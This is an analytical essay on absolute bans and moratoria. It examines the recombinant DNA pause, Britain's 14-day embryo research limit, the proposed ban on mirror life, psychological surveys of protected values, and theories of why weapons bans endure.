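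Berg and colleagues worried that joining DNA might cause a harm whose size nobody knew. They had never argued that it was wrong in itself, so it made sense to stop only until someone had assessed the risk. The rules that followed let scientists do the contained experiments that produced evidence about that risk. Under a permanent ban, the fear would have been much harder to disprove, and patients would have gone without the human insulin, made by engineered bacteria, that US regulators approved in 1982.

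The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Critics objected that this left out the ethical questions, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Berg later defended the omission, saying that time was short and such uses were still speculative. The narrow agenda made the pause easier to end, because no laboratory result could have settled whether people ought to redesign living things. The scientists who in 2015 made heritable genome editing conditional on a social consensus have since run into this difficulty. But the ethical questions remained, and in 1980 Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders wrote to President Jimmy Carter to say that nobody was overseeing them.

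### Why the embryo limit is 14 days

The first baby conceived by IVF was born in Britain in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules for IVF and for research on human embryos. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly released files to reconstruct the committee's work, including a November 1983 meeting spent entirely on whether to allow experiments on embryos.

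Warnock (1985) explains in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the committee's majority accepted embryo research because of its benefits, but did not want benefits to decide everything. Some scientists argued that any experiment was acceptable if the embryo felt no pain. Warnock replied that a scientist could then keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. The committee therefore recommended a limit of 14 days, a judgment she called "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive". The majority thought that destroying an embryo before that point was not morally significant.

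The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears around day 14. Once it is there, the embryo can no longer split into identical twins. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, from the British fertility charity PET, calls twinning an odd basis for the rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will become even one person. The nervous system starts to form later, though many people assume that the streak is its beginning.

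A limit based only on the embryo's stage of development would have been harder to enforce than a number of days. A scientist who broke it might claim that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have to settle each case. By contrast, Warnock (2017) wrote, "everyone can count up to 14". She admitted that the number could have been slightly different, but she thought it important to have "a fixed and invariable obstacle" to a slippery slope. The limit thus had an intrinsic reason, that an embryo comes to deserve protection as it develops, and a line-holding reason for being set in days.

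Seven of the 16 members dissented in some form on embryo research. Some held that any embryo deserves protection because it could become a person, so no time limit could satisfy them. Franklin describes the outcome as a pragmatic bargain in which research could continue under close surveillance. Scientists also had a reason to accept it, because a law would protect them from private prosecutions.

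Parliament enacted the limit in 1990, making it a crime in Britain to keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that comes sooner. The regulator cannot license an exception, so the rule is an absolute ban inside a licensing system. Other countries adopted similar limits, while scientists in the United States observed the rule without a law, according to a Baker Institute report (2022).

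### What happened when scientists reached day 13

For 26 years the limit had almost no effect on research. Before 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most lasted three to five. That year two teams reached 13 days and ended their experiments to comply with the rule, as Scientific American reported. This was the first real evidence that the limit restrained anyone, and scientists now had something to gain from changing it.

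Until 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, listed growing embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity. That year it took this off the list without putting it in another category, according to The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. The society asked scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions of whether to allow the research. It was criticized in an article published by the Royal Society of Canada for dropping the rule before these discussions, when the public might equally want a shorter limit. The change didn't override national laws, but countries without a law on the subject lost a clear standard.

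Proposals to change the law followed. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit (Bristows, *Human embryo research*). In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended the same limit (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for their project, and the regulator would enforce it as a condition of the licence. Parliament has not changed the law, so Britain's limit is still 14 days. France is also preparing to revise its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers how this might affect embryo research there.

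Scientists can now grow embryos for longer and expect to learn more from them, for example about miscarriage and how the spinal cord forms. None of these proposals depends on a discovery that a 20-day embryo matters less than people thought in 1984. The case for the limit has weakened, as the case against landmines did in Finland, because keeping the ban now means giving up more. Scientists also had less strategic reason to accept the limit once it began to stop work they could do.

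Warnock's argument that everyone can count to 14 doesn't justify choosing 14 over 30, since everyone can count to 30 too. Bristows, a law firm, uses the arbitrariness of 14 days to argue for allowing 28. Warnock thought that an extra two or three days could teach scientists a surprising amount. But the intuition behind the limit should carry more weight as the number of days rises. By day 30 the embryo has a beating heart and the tube that will become its brain and spinal cord has closed, and the committee had wanted to stop well before that.

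Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questions whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, since it prohibited something nobody could do. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she adds that the public learned about the benefits of an extension from the scientists who stand to gain from it. The first criticism is a little too strong, because researchers have obeyed the limit since 2016, when it began to restrict their work. The second is harder to dismiss. Supporters of embryo research once promised cures from embryonic stem cells, and Smajdor thinks those claims now look exaggerated.

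Opponents of embryo research predicted in 1990 that scientists would soon ignore the limit. They have not, probably in part because Warnock's fixed number would have made a breach obvious. But in 2017 she worried that opponents could say the rule had survived only because nobody had been able to break it. The international guidelines changed in 2021. If Parliament agrees to 30 days, it will have changed the limit openly and after long public consultation, rather than by failing to enforce it. Still, the next scientists to approach the limit will know that it can be changed.

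Scientists can also avoid the limit by using models of embryos, which they can now grow from stem cells without an egg or sperm. British law does not count these models as embryos, so the 14-day rule does not apply to them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the law to exclude them from the rule explicitly, but also to prohibit anyone from implanting one in a person or an animal. In Australia, where officials interpreted the law as treating the models as embryos, the research has almost stopped.

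### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules. It could produce them cheaply, and building one might teach scientists something about how life began.

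In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror cells, though several of them had wanted to. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had worked toward mirror cells but came to fear irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Scientists who give up their own project have little to gain from exaggerating its dangers. Adamala's earlier work also suggests that she didn't think making mirror cells was wrong in itself.

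The danger comes from the same property that makes the molecules useful. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and must cut up a germ's proteins to mount a full response. Both steps might fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* warns that an escaped mirror bacterium could kill people and spread through the environment.

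A mirror bacterium might struggle to find enough to eat, since most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. It could perhaps live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, which ordinary bacteria can grow on. A mirror bacterium that lived by photosynthesis would need even less from other organisms. It is uncertain how well any mirror bacterium would compete in the wild.

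"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance". This is strictly a moratorium, because evidence could end it. But the paper sets no date and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, whereas Berg and colleagues expected a meeting to deal with their questions within months. Until someone meets that burden, the rule works as an absolute ban.

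An invented example shows why they did not settle for containment, as the scientists at Asilomar had. Suppose that 20 laboratories each keep mirror bacteria for 20 years, and that each has a 0.1% chance of an escape per year. The chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. This would be tolerable for a germ that doctors could treat and that would die out, but not for one that might spread permanently. Containment also does nothing about deliberate misuse. An article in Think Global Health argues that once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker. The law on biological weapons already forbids making mirror bacteria as weapons, but not creating them for peaceful research.

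A ban would also sacrifice relatively little, because chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living organism. Deciding how early to stop is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles a cell's proteins, could help produce medicines, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. A ban that covered only whole organisms would let scientists come close to making one. A ban on the mirror ribosome would stop some useful work, and it would need a line-holding reason, namely that people who could easily take the last step eventually would. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though nearly everyone agrees that it should not exist.

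So far this agreement has produced recommendations rather than binding law. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as emerging. Existing safety rules may also be a poor fit for mirror life. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) argues that oversight based on particular organisms or DNA sequences is poorly suited to artificial cells, and proposes basing it on what a cell can do. A mirror bacterium would match no known germ, so a rule based on lists of known germs could miss it.

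New evidence could weaken or strengthen the case for a ban. Without making a mirror organism, scientists can expose immune cells to mirror proteins or test how ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If immune systems coped well, the ban's proponents would have to reconsider by their own standard. But such studies could not show how a whole mirror organism would behave in soil or in the sea. The only direct test is the one the proponents want to prevent, and Kass saw the same deadlock in proving human cloning safe.

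Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Glickstein puts the technology ten to 30 years away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of ten to 50. The present restraint is therefore as untested as the 14-day limit was in 1990, and scientists may find it harder to maintain once a laboratory can make most of the parts.

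## Is public support for absolute bans really absolute?

Kass and other defenders of bans appeal to what ordinary people find unthinkable. Since the 1990s, psychologists have given ordinary people, mostly Americans, a version of the removal test, asking whether they would still reject a practice if its benefits were enormous or its risks tiny. Many say they would. Some change their minds when researchers press them, and the number who hold firm depends heavily on how the question is worded.

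### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

A protected value is one that people refuse to trade for anything else, particularly money. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who, when asked how many animal species we should let die out each year, answers "none", whatever the circumstances. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values are rules about actions, not results. If so, people who hold them should think it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one. They should also get angry when someone proposes a trade, or insist that no trade is necessary. In five studies, people who refused trade-offs tended to respond in these ways, and their answers look like intrinsic reasons.

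The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this anger. *What's bad is easy* (2007) explains that a trade-off is taboo, in his sense, when it measures something like freedom on a scale foreign to it, such as dollars. In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or keep the money for other needs. Participants thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for hesitating. A politician asked about cloning therefore has a good reason to say "never" at once, whatever their private view.

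Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold these values. They interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 practices, including dumping trash in a river and raising children's IQ through genetic engineering. In 57% of their answers, the students said the practice was unacceptable however great the benefits. Half of them said this about raising IQ. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would justify each practice. They could do this for about half of their absolute answers, but changed only about a tenth of those answers as a result.

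A later online experiment with 63 people found a larger effect. Some participants had to think of exceptions for only half of the eight practices. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% for those practices and barely changed for the others. In another experiment, people who thought of an exception dropped their absolute answer 40% of the time, compared with 5% for people who could not think of one.

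People were also less absolute when the chance of harm was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Some said the wheat would be unacceptable if there was any chance of a given harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. But when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the chance of that harm was one in ten million, and about 8% of the time if it was one in ten.

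People with protected values may have treated a one-in-ten-million chance of harm as zero. A final experiment therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. The amount influenced them about as much as it did everyone else, although in earlier research such people had said that quantity did not matter.

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That goes a little too far, because most absolute answers stayed the same even when the researchers invited people to name exceptions. The samples were also small and made up largely of students. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that describing the same choice differently changed the decisions of people with few protected values but not those of people with strong ones, who were in this respect more consistent.

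Some people who say "never" also have a reason to keep a ban absolute even if exceptions would sometimes be justified, so they can admit that such exceptions exist without contradicting themselves. When Baron and Leshner offered a wider range of answers, people said in 9% of cases that a practice might sometimes be justified, but that it was best never to allow it because nobody could reliably recognise when. In the wheat experiment, people cited a slippery slope in a quarter of cases. An example of a justified exception does not refute either reason, because both rest on doubts about people's judgement.

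### When the forbidden weapon works better

In 2013 the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment on whether Americans consider nuclear weapons unusable. They told respondents about a terrorist laboratory building a nuclear bomb, and varied how likely a nuclear or a conventional strike was to destroy the laboratory. When both were equally likely to work, fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use mainly had a strategic reason, the fear of setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies.

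Sagan and Valentino described a harsher choice in 2017. In an imaginary war with Iran, the United States could continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city, killing 100,000 civilians, in the hope of forcing a surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb. When the number of civilian deaths was raised to two million, about 48% did.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged this view in 2020. They repeated a version of the experiment in which the United States would bomb the city with conventional weapons, and added questions about law and ethics. Americans strongly believed that targeting civilians was wrong, and Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

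These results are compatible if people apply moral rules mainly when something brings them to mind. Bartels (2008), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found evidence of this in a different setting. When people judged a harmful decision alone, the moral rules they endorsed affected whether they approved of it. When they judged both options together, their approval depended on the total harm, and no longer on whether someone had caused the harm or merely allowed it. Sagan and Valentino's respondents saw two options side by side, each with a death toll. A poll that asks only whether nuclear weapons are acceptable would probably find many more people who say "never".

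### Absolute opposition to modified food

The best-known evidence of widespread absolutism comes from *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016), a survey of Americans representative of the population in age, gender and income. Of the 803 whose answers the researchers could classify, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Most of these opponents (46% of the 803) also agreed that governments should prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", and the researchers classed them as moral absolutists.

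The absolutists felt more disgust than other opponents when they read about someone eating a modified tomato or drinking modified milk. They were also more easily disgusted in general. The researchers concluded that many opponents would not respond to evidence about risks and benefits. In a pilot study, they had asked 355 people online to rate ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries. Of those asked about absolutism before seeing the arguments, 35% were absolutists, compared with 29% of those asked afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

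But the pilot study was too small to show that arguments have no effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with anything from a slight rise in absolutism to a fall of about 16 percentage points. Baron and Leshner found a fall of 14 points when people thought of exceptions themselves, and the pilot could easily have missed an effect that large. People may also find their own exceptions more convincing than someone else's arguments.

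In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argue that the supposed absolutists oppose genetically modified food because they think it is harmful. They looked for a pamphlet, book or website that condemned modified organisms while admitting their benefits, and found none. In their reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. In Scott and colleagues' own figures, beliefs about risk also predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did.

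This does not prove that the opposition is based on harm, because people who already dislike a technology may come to believe that it is dangerous. But Gray and Schein's criticism exposes a weakness in the removal test. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may be unable to take seriously a question that assumes the risks are minor, and might answer "ban it" without considering a world in which the food is safe.

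The emotion behind the opposition is also in dispute. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, suspected that people who call something "disgusting" often mean only that they dislike it. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog mess. Three weeks earlier or later, the same students rated how far each event made them feel nauseated, creeped out or disapproving. In a later survey that seemed unrelated, they said whether they agreed that modified food should be restricted however great its benefits.

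Students who found the events more "disgusting" were somewhat more likely to favour such restrictions, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was also 0.25 for feeling creeped out, but only 0.03 for nausea and related reactions. In a follow-up, 35 of 42 students said that being creeped out mostly meant feeling nervous or uneasy. Royzman and colleagues concluded that fear of vague threats explains absolute opposition better than disgust does.

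A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people, so neither emotion explains much. Only one of the seven events involved food, which may make nausea a poor measure of disgust in this study. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues defended the measure in *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (2018) after two of the original researchers criticised it. The students also agreed to something weaker than a ban, since a person who wants only warning labels could favour "restrictions" whatever the benefits. Royzman and colleagues suspected that such answers were unreflective and that a good counterexample might change them.

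Royzman and colleagues suggest that if people oppose the technology out of fear, learning how it works might reduce their opposition. Opposition based on disgust would probably persist whatever safety studies found. Kass rested much of his case against cloning on how revolting people find it. When the philosopher Joshua May surveyed Americans for a 2016 study, most called human cloning immoral and wanted it to be illegal, but only about a third said they felt disgust. Anxiety was the most common negative emotion, and many people were simply curious.

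### Refusing a technology without wanting to ban it

A person can refuse ever to use a technology and still think others should be free to use it. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) measured the two attitudes separately in an October 2025 survey of 5,556 Americans. Each person read about one imaginary treatment for ageing skin, infections or mental performance. The treatment was an implant, a genetic edit affecting only the patient, or an edit the patient's descendants would inherit. The researchers also varied whether it would restore normal function or raise someone above it, and whether it carried a 1% risk of mild or severe side effects.

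About 53% said they would have the treatment. In the health and performance scenarios, the researchers asked everyone who declined what would change their mind, offering up to ten extra years of healthy life or double their salary. About 28% of all respondents in these scenarios said they would refuse whatever the benefit. This share was 32% when the treatment enhanced people and 22% when it restored them to normal. Severe side effects raised it only from 26% to 29%, and whether descendants would inherit the change made no clear difference.

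The purpose of the treatment mattered more than its danger, which Immordino and colleagues take as a sign that many refusals are matters of principle. But refusing something for oneself need not be a moral judgment. Many people would not skydive for any sum but have no moral objection to it. When asked to explain their answers in their own words, only 26% of the firm refusers mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, while 18% mentioned safety. On a checklist of ethical concerns, 48% of the firm refusers ticked playing God or crossing religious boundaries, but the list may have reminded some of them of a concern that had not influenced their decision.

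Only about 6% of respondents chose total prohibition on a scale that started at no regulation, and the most popular choice was to keep the treatment legal under strict control. Even among people who refused the treatment at any benefit, only about 13% wanted to prohibit it. These people made up 28% of respondents in the health and performance scenarios, which suggests that about 4% of respondents in those scenarios (0.28 × 0.13) both refused the treatment at any benefit and wanted it banned for everyone. Respondents wanted slightly stricter rules for heritable edits, but were no more likely to want a ban.

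The survey asked respondents about a treatment for themselves that would also affect their descendants, not about editing embryos. They might be stricter about an experiment on someone else's future child. Their preference for restoring normal function over enhancement matches the distinction that the 2020 commission on heritable editing tried to draw.

People may be more protective of food and animals than of human bodies, but the form of the question probably also helps explain the gap between 6% and the 46% in the food survey. Scott and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with a ban, while Immordino and colleagues offered several kinds of regulation short of one. Baron and Leshner saw a similar effect when they added milder options to a nearly identical list of practices. Absolute answers fell from 57% of the total in their first experiment to 38% in the second, though the participants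 were different. Some people apparently choose "never" from two options because it is the closest to the strict rule they want.

### What opinion can show about laws

Public support for an absolute ban does not translate directly into law. Nearly half of the Americans in the food survey wanted a ban whatever the benefits, yet Scott and colleagues note that many packaged foods in the United States contain modified corn or soybeans. The reverse is true of heritable editing, which Congress blocks even though few Americans in the 2025 survey wanted to prohibit treatments whose effects would be inherited. Organised interests probably explain part of the difference. Farmers and seed companies profit from modified crops, while until recently hardly any company wanted to edit embryos.

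Surveys also can't show why a government adopted a ban. Public opinion can put a subject on the agenda, but officials can then decide it on other grounds, as Nixon did when he treated chemical and biological weapons differently.

Surveys are more useful for predicting how people might respond to a proposed exception. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, the people most likely to abandon an absolute answer were those who could imagine a case in which the practice was justified. A family trying to avoid a fatal inherited disease is such a case, and campaigners can publicize it. If the experiments are a guide, some opponents of heritable editing would then accept an exception, while others would stay opposed however good the safety data became. The studies were too small, and their questions too different, to estimate how many people would be in each group.

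A government can still have good reason to write an absolute rule even when few of its citizens hold absolute views. Warnock's 14-day limit, for example, is easy to enforce whether or not anyone believes the fifteenth day has special moral significance.

For the same reason, absolute wording in a law is weak evidence that its drafters had an intrinsic reason for the ban. They may have wanted a rule easy to enforce, or, as Tetlock's experiment suggests, they may have known that voters distrust leaders who seem to be weighing the unthinkable. The five countries that left the mine treaty had accepted equally absolute wording.

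## Does the type of justification predict whether a ban lasts?

Most scholars of arms control explain lasting bans by stigma, low usefulness, verification, or the ability of people with different reasons to support one rule. This differs from the natural expectation that a ban should last as long as the reason for it, which would make bans with intrinsic reasons last longest.

### Stigma

The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that states treat gas as a special case because of its history. People had condemned poison for centuries, and the Hague declaration of 1899 outlawed gas shells before any army had fired one, so later uses of gas looked like violations, while other frightening inventions, such as the submarine, came to seem normal. Price rejected cruelty and uselessness as explanations because armies accept other weapons that are just as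 cruel, and gas has some military value.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint on gas in the Second World War, but it does not explain restraint in the Pacific well. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas. American planners had considered using it on islands where the defenders were dug into caves, but the United States did not do so.

Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States fought enemies without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and never used its own. Some officials thought nuclear weapons would be useful but felt that public opinion at home and abroad ruled them out. For this reason, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to end the taboo in 1953.

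Stigma has done much less to stop countries from owning nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, and none has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them outright. Even the prohibition on use is incomplete. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using the weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival were at stake.

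### Usefulness, substitutes and narrow wording

A rival explanation is that states ban what they can do without. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, quotes a scholar who concluded in 1928 that the law restricts weapons roughly in inverse proportion to their effectiveness. Crootof examined nine weapons that states or campaigners had tried to ban, from the crossbow to the blinding laser, and found eight traits that successful bans tend to share. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, carried out a similar study. Crootof then merged the two lists in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), written to dispute the use of that ban as a model for autonomous weapons. On the merged list, a ban is more likely to succeed if:

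- the weapon is ineffective
- armies can achieve much the same thing by other means
- the weapon resembles familiar ones, so states understand its uses and effects
- states have already regulated it or something similar
- it is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance
- no state has yet built it into its armed forces
- its injuries are excessive by the standards of current medical care
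- nobody can use it without endangering civilians indiscriminately
- it is notorious enough to alarm the public and attract campaigners
- enough states are committed to regulating it
- the ban is clear and narrow
- other states can identify violations.

Whether a ban lasts seems to depend most on how effective the weapon is and whether it has substitutes. According to Crootof, most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and the only way to achieve some goal. An army that gives up permanently blinding lasers, by contrast, can still use dazzlers. A narrow, clear ban also helps because a government knows what it is giving up and its weapons designers know what not to spend money on.

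Claims of excessive injury or indiscriminate harm make less difference than one might expect. Nearly every campaign makes such claims, and governments can disagree about them in good faith. Almost everyone accepts that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate, yet the nuclear powers will not join a ban on them. Earlier regulation helps only until the technology improves, as with the ban on bombing from balloons.

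Crootof thinks states will sometimes ban useful weapons, and gives gas as the main example. Another possible example was the American decision in 2014 to stop acquiring anti-personnel mines, even though officials still saw military value in them. That example is weaker now that the United States has relaxed its limits on using mines. Including commitment in the list also does little to explain why bans succeed, because a ban that states are committed to will succeed almost by definition.

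### Verification and the ability to comply

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish between whether a ban is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to the political order. A ban is more feasible when the line is clear, states are able to obey it, they can tell that others are obeying, and few states have to agree.

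The rules on submarines failed because navies could not obey them in practice. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship until it had moved the passengers and crew to safety. But a submarine has no room for them and relies on staying hidden. Nearly all the major naval powers accepted the rule, and according to Crootof every state with submarines except Japan broke it in the Second World War. The rule collapsed even though its moral justification, that drowning civilian sailors is wrong, still held.

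Scharre and Lamberth think states need to be able to verify what their rivals are doing, but not necessarily through inspections. Shipyards are hard to hide, and satellites can count missile silos. Inspections matter most for weapons that a government can make in secret, so the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors is a particular problem. Lena Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution combines this explanation with one based on stigma, describing the modern ban on chemical weapons as a taboo that monitoring institutions reinforce.

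A ban's legal form seems to matter little to whether it lasts. Scharre and Lamberth found that states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. For example, no treaty covered the saw-backed bayonet, but Germany withdrew it in the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

### Agreement without a shared reason

In a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that people often agree on a particular rule without agreeing on the principle behind it. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for instance, though some care about the animals, some about the ecosystem and some about God's creation. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep disagreements live under the same law. They might also be more durable than agreements based on one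 theory, because refuting one rationale would not remove everyone's support.

Whether several reasons make a ban sturdier depends on how many of its supporters it needs. Suppose that three groups support a ban for different reasons, and that each reason independently has a 30% chance of losing its force within 20 years. If any one group can keep the ban in place, it falls only when all three reasons fail, with a probability of

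0.3³ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. If the ban needs all three groups, the probability that it falls is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. A national law is often closer to the first case, because repeal takes a majority. A weapons ban among rivals is closer to the second, since one army's return to the weapon can bring the others back. The reasons may also fail together, as they did when the war in Ukraine changed the views of several governments about mines.

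### Comparing the cases

The table below compares fourteen limits on weapons and research. "Usefulness" means how useful the people who gave up the weapon or research thought it was to them. The deciding reason is uncertain in most cases.

| Limit | Stated reason | Probable deciding reason | Usefulness | Verification | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bows and crossbows, 1139 | Hateful to God | Unclear | High | None | Rulers ignored it |
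| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Danger to undefended towns | Nobody could aim them yet | Low, then high | None | Lapsed |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unnecessary suffering | Armies had none to lose | Unknown, then seemed high | None | Broken in the First World War |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Unnecessary suffering | Ordinary bullets were enough | Low | None | Mostly held between armies |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Condemned by world opinion | Stigma and fear of retaliation | Modest | None | Broken mainly against victims who could not retaliate |
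| Biological weapons, 1972 | Mass destruction, repugnance | Low military value | Low for the US, higher for the Soviet Union | None | Secret violations, but no state defends the weapons |
| Having chemical weapons, 1993 | To rule out their use | Modest value and stigma | Modest | Inspections | Nearly all declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Unnecessary suffering | Public discomfort, little military need | Low to modest | None | No confirmed violation |
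| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Harm to civilians | Harm outweighed a small benefit | Low, then higher near Russia | Reports on stocks | Five states left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Harm to civilians | Harm outweighed the benefit | Modest | Reports on stocks | One state left |
| Reproductive cloning, from 1997 | Safety, dignity | Safety, with low demand | Low | National regulators | No confirmed birth |
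| Heritable editing, from 1990 | Safety, dignity | Mainly safety | Low, now rising | National regulators | One known breach, and proposals to allow exceptions |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Unknown hazards | The same | High | None | Everyone complied until it ended |
| British 14-day embryo limit, 1990 | The embryo's moral status | Political bargain | None, then rising from 2016 | Licences | Kept, but official advisers want to extend it |

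The usefulness of a technology best matches whether limits on it lasted. Where usefulness was high or rose, people broke the limit, withdrew from it, let it end or proposed to relax it. The limits on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and cloning, which required their supporters to give up little, have largely held. But usefulness does not explain every case. Even the threat of gas is useful, because troops in masks see, breathe and shoot less well. Scharre and Lamberth think many more states would use gas if only military value mattered. Scientists also obeyed the pause on recombinant DNA, although it halted promising research. Countries can also disagree about how useful a weapon is. The Soviet Union spent decades on germ weapons that the Americans considered barely usable.

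The stigma theory doesn't fit landmines well. Few weapons have had a worse reputation, and the campaign against them won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, yet five democracies openly left the treaty. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is also a problem for the theory, since he kept the chemical weapons he called repugnant. For germ weapons, stigma explains governments' statements better than their actions.

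Verification is a poor predictor of whether a ban lasts. Bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held without inspectors, while Syria used gas while party to a treaty that had them. Inspectors can reveal cheating, but they cannot stop a member from leaving. The states that left the mine ban followed its exit procedure, so better monitoring would not have kept them in.

The UN talks on cloning are the strongest counterexample to the theory that a ban is more likely to last when people support it for different reasons. Almost every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on whether to ban research cloning too. People with different reasons can support the same rule only if those reasons lead them to the same line, or if they can leave the line vague. By contrast, members of the Warnock committee's majority could disagree about what made an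 embryo matter and still accept a 14-day limit on embryo research.

### Do intrinsic reasons last longer?

Scharre and Lamberth also list the motives and outcomes of arms control attempts from ancient India to the present, which allows a rough test of whether the motive matters. For ten attempts with a known outcome, the only motive they list is avoiding unnecessary suffering. Nine of these at least largely succeeded, and the exception was the 1899 ban on gas shells. Another eight aimed only to protect civilians. Scharre and Lamberth rate just two of these, the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, as generally successful, and they did so before the recent withdrawals.

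If motive made no difference, a gap this large in favor of the suffering group would occur by chance about once in 110 tries. The result seems to support the idea that bans last longer when the reasons for them are intrinsic, since the objection to unnecessary suffering is partly intrinsic and the aim of reducing civilian deaths is harm-based.

The two groups also differ in other ways. The bans on cruel injuries cover weapons that armies could give up with little loss, such as poisoned bullets and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The attempts to protect civilians covered bombers and submarines, which were among the most valuable weapons of the last century. Four of those eight attempts also restricted a weapon's use instead of banning it, and none of the four fully succeeded. Usefulness and the form of the rule could therefore account for the whole gap between the groups. The cases are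 also not independent, because several concern the same weapon at different dates.

A fairer test would be a ban on something very useful, made for an intrinsic reason. The church's ban on archery is one example, and it failed, though the real reason for the ban is unclear. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research comes closer, because it has prevented useful research since 2016. It has survived those ten years, but it is also easy to enforce.

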